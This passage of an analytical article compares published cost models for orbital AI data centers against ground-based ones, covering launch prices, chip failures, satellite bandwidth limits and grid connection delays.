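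Forethought also mentions a saving that it does not model. It expects cheap silicon panels to lose 8% of their output a year, so it makes them about 52% larger to supply full power at the end of the satellite's life. But by then 38% of the chips would have failed, leaving 62% to power, while the panels would still produce 66% of their original output. A satellite designed to lose computing capacity over time could therefore do without most of the extra panel area.

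Nobody has run enough AI chips in orbit to know their failure rate there. Nishball and colleagues estimate that 3% to 6% of chips on the ground fail each year in ways that need human attention. Without repairs, 14% of the chips would be dead after five years at the lower rate and 27% at the higher rate. Chips sent to orbit would avoid dust and humidity, but they would face radiation and the shaking of launch. A failed pump or pointing system could also take all of a satellite's chips out of service at once.

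### Replacing everything every five years

Satellites' short lives are less of a disadvantage than they might be, because AI companies replace their chips every few years anyway, but discarding the rest of the satellite is wasteful. Turyshev has studied whether robots could exchange the computers and leave the panels in place. Tomaswick (2026), in *Can Orbital AI Data Centers Ever Beat Earth on Price?*, summarizes the results for an operator that replaces its computers every four years. Replacing only the computing modules would cut the cargo by 43% compared with launching whole new satellites, but the cost per calculation would fall by only 10%, because the new processors and memory are so expensive. Replacing only the AI chips would make the system 15% more expensive than one with entirely new computers, because the old network equipment would limit the new chips and cut output by 17%.

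Even with modular replacement, a one-gigawatt system would need 320,000 new modules a year, together weighing 12,000 tonnes. At $200 per kilogram, launching them would cost $2,400 per kilowatt every year, which is near the top of the range Google gives for electricity on the ground.

A fleet of robots would also have to install replacement parts. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) plans for hundreds of standardized repair operations per megawatt per year, with parts that robots can pull out and plug in. No servicing system has come close to that rate. Even on Boston Consulting Group's fairly optimistic schedule, in-orbit maintenance is more than ten years from full operational readiness.

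Operators would also have to dispose of old modules. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (Van Berkel, 2026) cites a simulation by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration in which 10,000 tonnes of satellites burn up in the atmosphere each year. In the simulation, the resulting aluminum oxide changes temperatures in the upper atmosphere by 1.5 °C and affects the ozone hole. One gigawatt of computing would exceed that annual tonnage if all its old modules burned up.

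### Why the cost models disagree

Several groups have compared the full cost of computing in orbit and on the ground, with very different results. Forethought assumes the chips cost $25.6 billion per gigawatt in every case and varies the launch price, the weight of the satellite and the power supply on the ground. It estimates that an orbital data center would cost $48.2 billion per gigawatt over five years at a launch price of $250 per kilogram, $35.0 billion at $100 and $30.3 billion at $50, compared with $37.6 billion for a data center on the grid.

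Elbert, Werlé and colleagues (2026) model costs over 20 years instead of five in *Space-Based Data Centers*, a Boston Consulting Group study. They estimate costs of $660 million to $750 million per megawatt in orbit and $230 million to $300 million on the ground. They expect the gap to shrink but not to close.

| Model and case | Launch price ($/kg) | Orbit ÷ ground |
|---|---|---|
| Nishball and colleagues, 2026 | 1,400–1,800 | 4.4 |
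| Nishball and colleagues, early 2030s | Lower | About 1.3 |
| Elbert and colleagues, today | 1,500 | 2.5–3 |
| Elbert and colleagues, in 5 to 10 years | About 500 | 1.5–1.8 |
| Elbert and colleagues, Starship fully successful | Lower | 1.1–1.2 |
| Forethought, conservative | 250 | 1.3 |
| Turyshev's later paper, in Tomaswick's summary | 100 | 1.2–1.3 |
| Forethought, median | 100 | 0.9 |
| Forethought, optimistic | 50 | 0.8 |

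Forethought gives no result for $200 per kilogram. Linear interpolation between its two nearest cases, $250 and $100, suggests a cost of about $44 billion per gigawatt, 16% more than for a data center on the ground. The $100 case, its median, also assumes a lighter satellite, so cheaper launch accounts for only part of the saving between the two.

The launch price explains much of the spread in the table, though all the groups expect it to fall a long way. Even at the same price of $100 per kilogram, Turyshev finds orbital computing 19% to 29% more expensive than computing on the ground, while Forethought finds it 7% cheaper.

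Most of the remaining disagreement comes from the cost of building the satellite. In Forethought's slow scenario, 1,095 Starship flights carry about 4 gigawatts, which at 150 tonnes a flight is 41 kg per kilowatt. If its conservative case uses a similar weight, launch accounts for about $10,000 per kilowatt, leaving only about $6,000 to build the satellite before the allowance for failures. Nishball and colleagues' estimate of the construction cost in 2026 is eight times as high. Changing only their launch price to $200 per kilogram would cut the upfront cost of their orbital cluster from $4.1 million to about $2.7 million, still almost twice the $1.4 million on the ground. Their model does not reach parity until about 2040, because radiators and panels must also become much cheaper.

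Failures matter more in the Boston Consulting Group model. Elbert and colleagues say chips for orbit cost $330 million to $375 million per megawatt over 20 years, about half the orbital total. That is more than the cost of an entire data center on the ground, including its chips, so their operator must be buying many more chips for orbit, or more expensive ones. In their forecast for the next five to ten years, cutting the satellite failure rate from 30% to 10% lowers the orbital premium from 80% to 50% with no change in launch price.

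Higher electricity prices could also close the gap. Turyshev finds that computing in orbit costs the same as on the ground when electricity is about 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, three times what industrial customers pay in Texas. A rough check supports his figure. Raising the price from 8 to 25 cents adds about $8,000 to $10,000 per kilowatt over five years, which is around a fifth of the cost of a ground data center and close to the extra cost he estimates for orbit.

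Bain & Company also assumes chips cost the same in orbit as on Earth, and it expects orbital data centers to begin growing in the early 2030s. In May 2026, Forethought expected them to become competitive within three to five years if Starship stayed on track, but to supply little of the world's computing before 2030.

### "Up to 100 times" and "two years, maybe three"

Amanda Peterson Corio, Google's head of data center energy, gave a far higher estimate than any of these models. She told a conference in Napa Valley, California, that an orbital data center could cost up to 100 times as much as one on the ground. The Information reported that she also called for exploring all the options on Earth first.

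TechRadar's account of the speech does not break down the number, so it is uncertain what she was comparing. The short seller Jim Chanos took it as the cost of a whole data center and, assuming $50 billion per gigawatt on the ground, calculated $5 trillion per gigawatt in orbit, or $5 million per kilowatt. Nishball and colleagues' orbital cluster, launched on a Falcon 9, costs about $134,000 per kilowatt up front, so the remark is very hard to defend as an estimate for a large orbital data center, even at today's prices.

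Google's prototype satellite generates about 1 kW. A one-off spacecraft of its size, about that of a refrigerator, could plausibly cost $5 million to build and launch. At that price, computing on it would cost about 100 times as much per kilowatt as on the ground.

Corio may also have meant energy alone, since her job is in energy. At SpaceX's shared-flight rate of $7,000 per kilogram, launching Turyshev's sample cluster, which weighs 49 kg per kilowatt, would cost about $69,000 per kilowatt per year when spread over five years. That is 120 times the lowest electricity cost in Google's range and 23 times the highest.

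Ratios like these depend heavily on which costs they include. Futurum Group's *Terrestrial Data Centers Are Getting Expensive Enough to Make Space Cheap* (2026) estimates that, before chips, a data center costs $75 per watt in orbit and $17 on the ground, a ratio of about 4.5. Adding $32 per watt for chips to both sides reduces the ratio to 2.2. More expensive chips would reduce it further, but each chip that failed in orbit would then be a bigger loss.

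Corio seems most likely to have meant present prices. If so, her remark does not contradict the Suncatcher paper, which is about the mid-2030s.

Elon Musk's forecast is harder to reconcile with the evidence. In January 2026 he said space would be the cheapest place for AI "within two years, maybe three", which means by January 2029 at the latest. He had predicted the same thing in October 2025, according to van Berkel. More recently he wrote that around the end of 2028, the computing SpaceX puts into orbit each month will probably overtake what is built on the ground.

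Google's Travis Beals expects orbital computing to take more than five years to become competitive. Forethought's range of three to five years begins a few months after Musk's ends, and the other models' dates are later still. SpaceX hopes to start deploying its AI satellites only in late 2027. For Musk to be right, the company would have to make Starship's upper stage reusable, build AI1 at its promised weight, and cut each satellite's cost, excluding chips, to a few hundred thousand dollars, all within about a year after the first ones fly.

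SpaceX may be better placed than the models suggest, because its computing may earn a lot. TechRadar reports that SpaceX's finance chief told investors in October that new computing pays for itself in under a year at current rental rates. If so, SpaceX could make money in orbit even while costs there were well above those on the ground. But it would make more money on the ground, so high rental rates strengthen the case for orbit only when SpaceX can't find enough sites and power on Earth.

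### Links that favor answering over training

A kilowatt in orbit may also be worth less than one on the ground, because it can't power every kind of computing. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, while inference, the process of answering users' questions, can run on one satellite or a few.

Van Berkel compares 8,000 data center racks with 8,000 satellites of about the same power, roughly a gigawatt in each case. His measure is how much data one half of the machines can send to the other half at once. On the ground, every rack can have its own path across the network, so the capacity grows in proportion to the number of racks. Satellites pass data from neighbor to neighbor. If they fly in a cubic formation, the number of links between the two halves is

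8,000^(2/3) = 400

In a flat formation it is the square root of 8,000, or about 89.

With the 10 terabits per second that Google plans for each link, the cubic formation could carry 4,000 terabits per second between its halves. On the ground, the figure is about 230,000 terabits per second, or 58 times as much, if each rack holds 72 chips with 0.8 terabits per second each. Software can make much of this difference irrelevant by arranging the work so that most data travels only between neighbors. Van Berkel still concludes that training the largest models in orbit is unlikely to be competitive, while inference may be feasible.

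Cluster size is also a limit. Google's example cluster has 81 satellites, which at 100 kilowatts each would have about 8 megawatts in total. Van Berkel estimates that training leading models uses tens of megawatts, and that this figure is growing by a factor of 2.2 each year.

Saving a model's training progress on the ground would also strain the connection to Earth. Each saved copy of a model with 70 billion parameters takes up about a terabyte, according to Tomaswick. Sending one down every hour requires about 2.2 gigabits per second, slightly more than the 2 that Turyshev allows for each megawatt. An operator could avoid this by keeping most of the copies in orbit.

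Tomaswick goes further and doubts that orbital data centers can serve ordinary users soon because of limited bandwidth. That seems too pessimistic for text, though perhaps not for video. Nishball and colleagues measure about 5,100 tokens, or word fragments, per second from one B300 chip. A megawatt of these chips would produce about 2.7 million tokens per second. At four bytes per token, sending the answers would take 86 megabits per second, or 4% of Turyshev's allowance. Questions and documents sent up to the satellite could be ten times as long and still fit.

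Delay is tolerable too. *Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space* (2026) examines splitting the work of one answer between satellites. At a distance of 100 km, the signal takes a third of a millisecond, and the user waits for it only once per request. The dawn-dusk orbit causes longer delays because it is suited to solar power rather than to reaching users quickly. A satellite passes over any given ground station for only five to seven minutes, and relaying an answer from the far side of the Earth can add 30 to 80 milliseconds each way.

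Elbert and colleagues think the natural market for orbital computing is work that can wait, such as translating documents in bulk or generating video overnight. They expect this work to make up 40% to 45% of the AI data center market by 2030. Processing satellite images is an even better fit, because computers in orbit can send down the few results that matter instead of all the images. An operator serving these markets doesn't need to match prices on the ground for every kind of computing, but it can't switch a satellite to training when demand for bulk work is low.

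### What a year's delay on the ground is worth

The best argument for paying more for a data center in orbit is that one on the ground may have to wait years for power. Nishball and colleagues report that a grid connection now takes about seven years in practice in the territory of PJM, the grid operator that serves Northern Virginia. Harper cites average queues of seven to ten years in Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin. The data center itself takes one to three years to build.

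Nishball and colleagues estimate that getting 200 megawatts running six months early is worth $400 million to $500 million. That is $2,000 to $2,500 per kilowatt, or about $4,000 to $5,000 per kilowatt-year. Revenue would be higher, at $12,000 to $13,000 per kilowatt-year, but the owner would have to spend much of it on chips and running costs. A company that has already bought its chips loses more by waiting, about $8,300 per kilowatt in depreciation and interest for each idle year.

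The table shows how long a delay would have to be before orbit's extra cost was worth paying.

| Comparison | Extra cost of orbit over five years ($/kW) | Delay that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Nishball and colleagues, 2026 | 193,000 | About 40 to 50 years |
| The cost table above, at $200/kg | 21,800 | 4.4 to 5.5 years |
| Forethought, at about $200/kg | 6,200 | 15 to 19 months |

At $200 per kilogram, avoiding a seven-year queue would justify going to orbit under either estimate. This is the strongest result for Google's target price in the comparison, and it does not require computing in orbit to be as cheap as on the ground. But the queue is avoided only once, and the extra cost recurs with every new generation of satellites.

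It also assumes that the company would otherwise wait seven years for a grid connection instead of generating its own power. Nishball and colleagues estimate that a data center with on-site generation costs $15 million to $20 million per megawatt, compared with $12 million to $15 million on the grid. The difference is at most $8,000 per kilowatt, for a building that lasts 15 years. Electricity from on-site plants costs 11 to 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, while grid power already reaches 15 cents in major US markets. Musk's own company xAI brought its Memphis data center online in 122 days. Orbital computing therefore has to compete with data centers that run on their own gas turbines.

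Turbines, transformers and electricians could all run short. Nishball and colleagues expect costs above $20 million per megawatt once the industry has used up the easier sources of power. For the next few years, though, they think chips will be in short supply. They expect more data center space in 2027 than there are chips to fill it. Orbital data centers need the same chips, so putting them in orbit does not make computing available any sooner while the chip shortage lasts.

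Advocates of orbital data centers often overstate how much land and water matter. Forethought estimates that running 100 gigawatts of data centers on solar power would take 5,000 to 10,000 square kilometers of land, mostly for the panels, or 50 to 100 square meters per kilowatt. At $2 per square meter, which is more than average American cropland costs, the land would cost $100 to $200 per kilowatt. Forethought also thinks data centers would remain a small part of US water use even if they grew a hundredfold.

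Permission to build on Earth is the scarcer resource. One industry tracker counted over $98 billion of US projects that local resistance had blocked or delayed by mid-2025, which would be about 2 gigawatts at current costs. In October 2026, a Virginia senator proposed a three-year statewide moratorium on data centers, according to Data Center Dynamics. A three-year wait would cost a developer $12,000 to $15,000 per kilowatt, but most could build in another state for much less.

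Corio also blames permits and the studies that utilities require before connecting a new customer. She thinks the United States has enough power. If she is right, changing the rules could remove much of orbit's advantage before Starship is cheap enough to exploit it. But if opposition keeps growing in one state after another, companies might pay the extra $6,000 to $22,000 per kilowatt because no one on the ground will accept their data centers.
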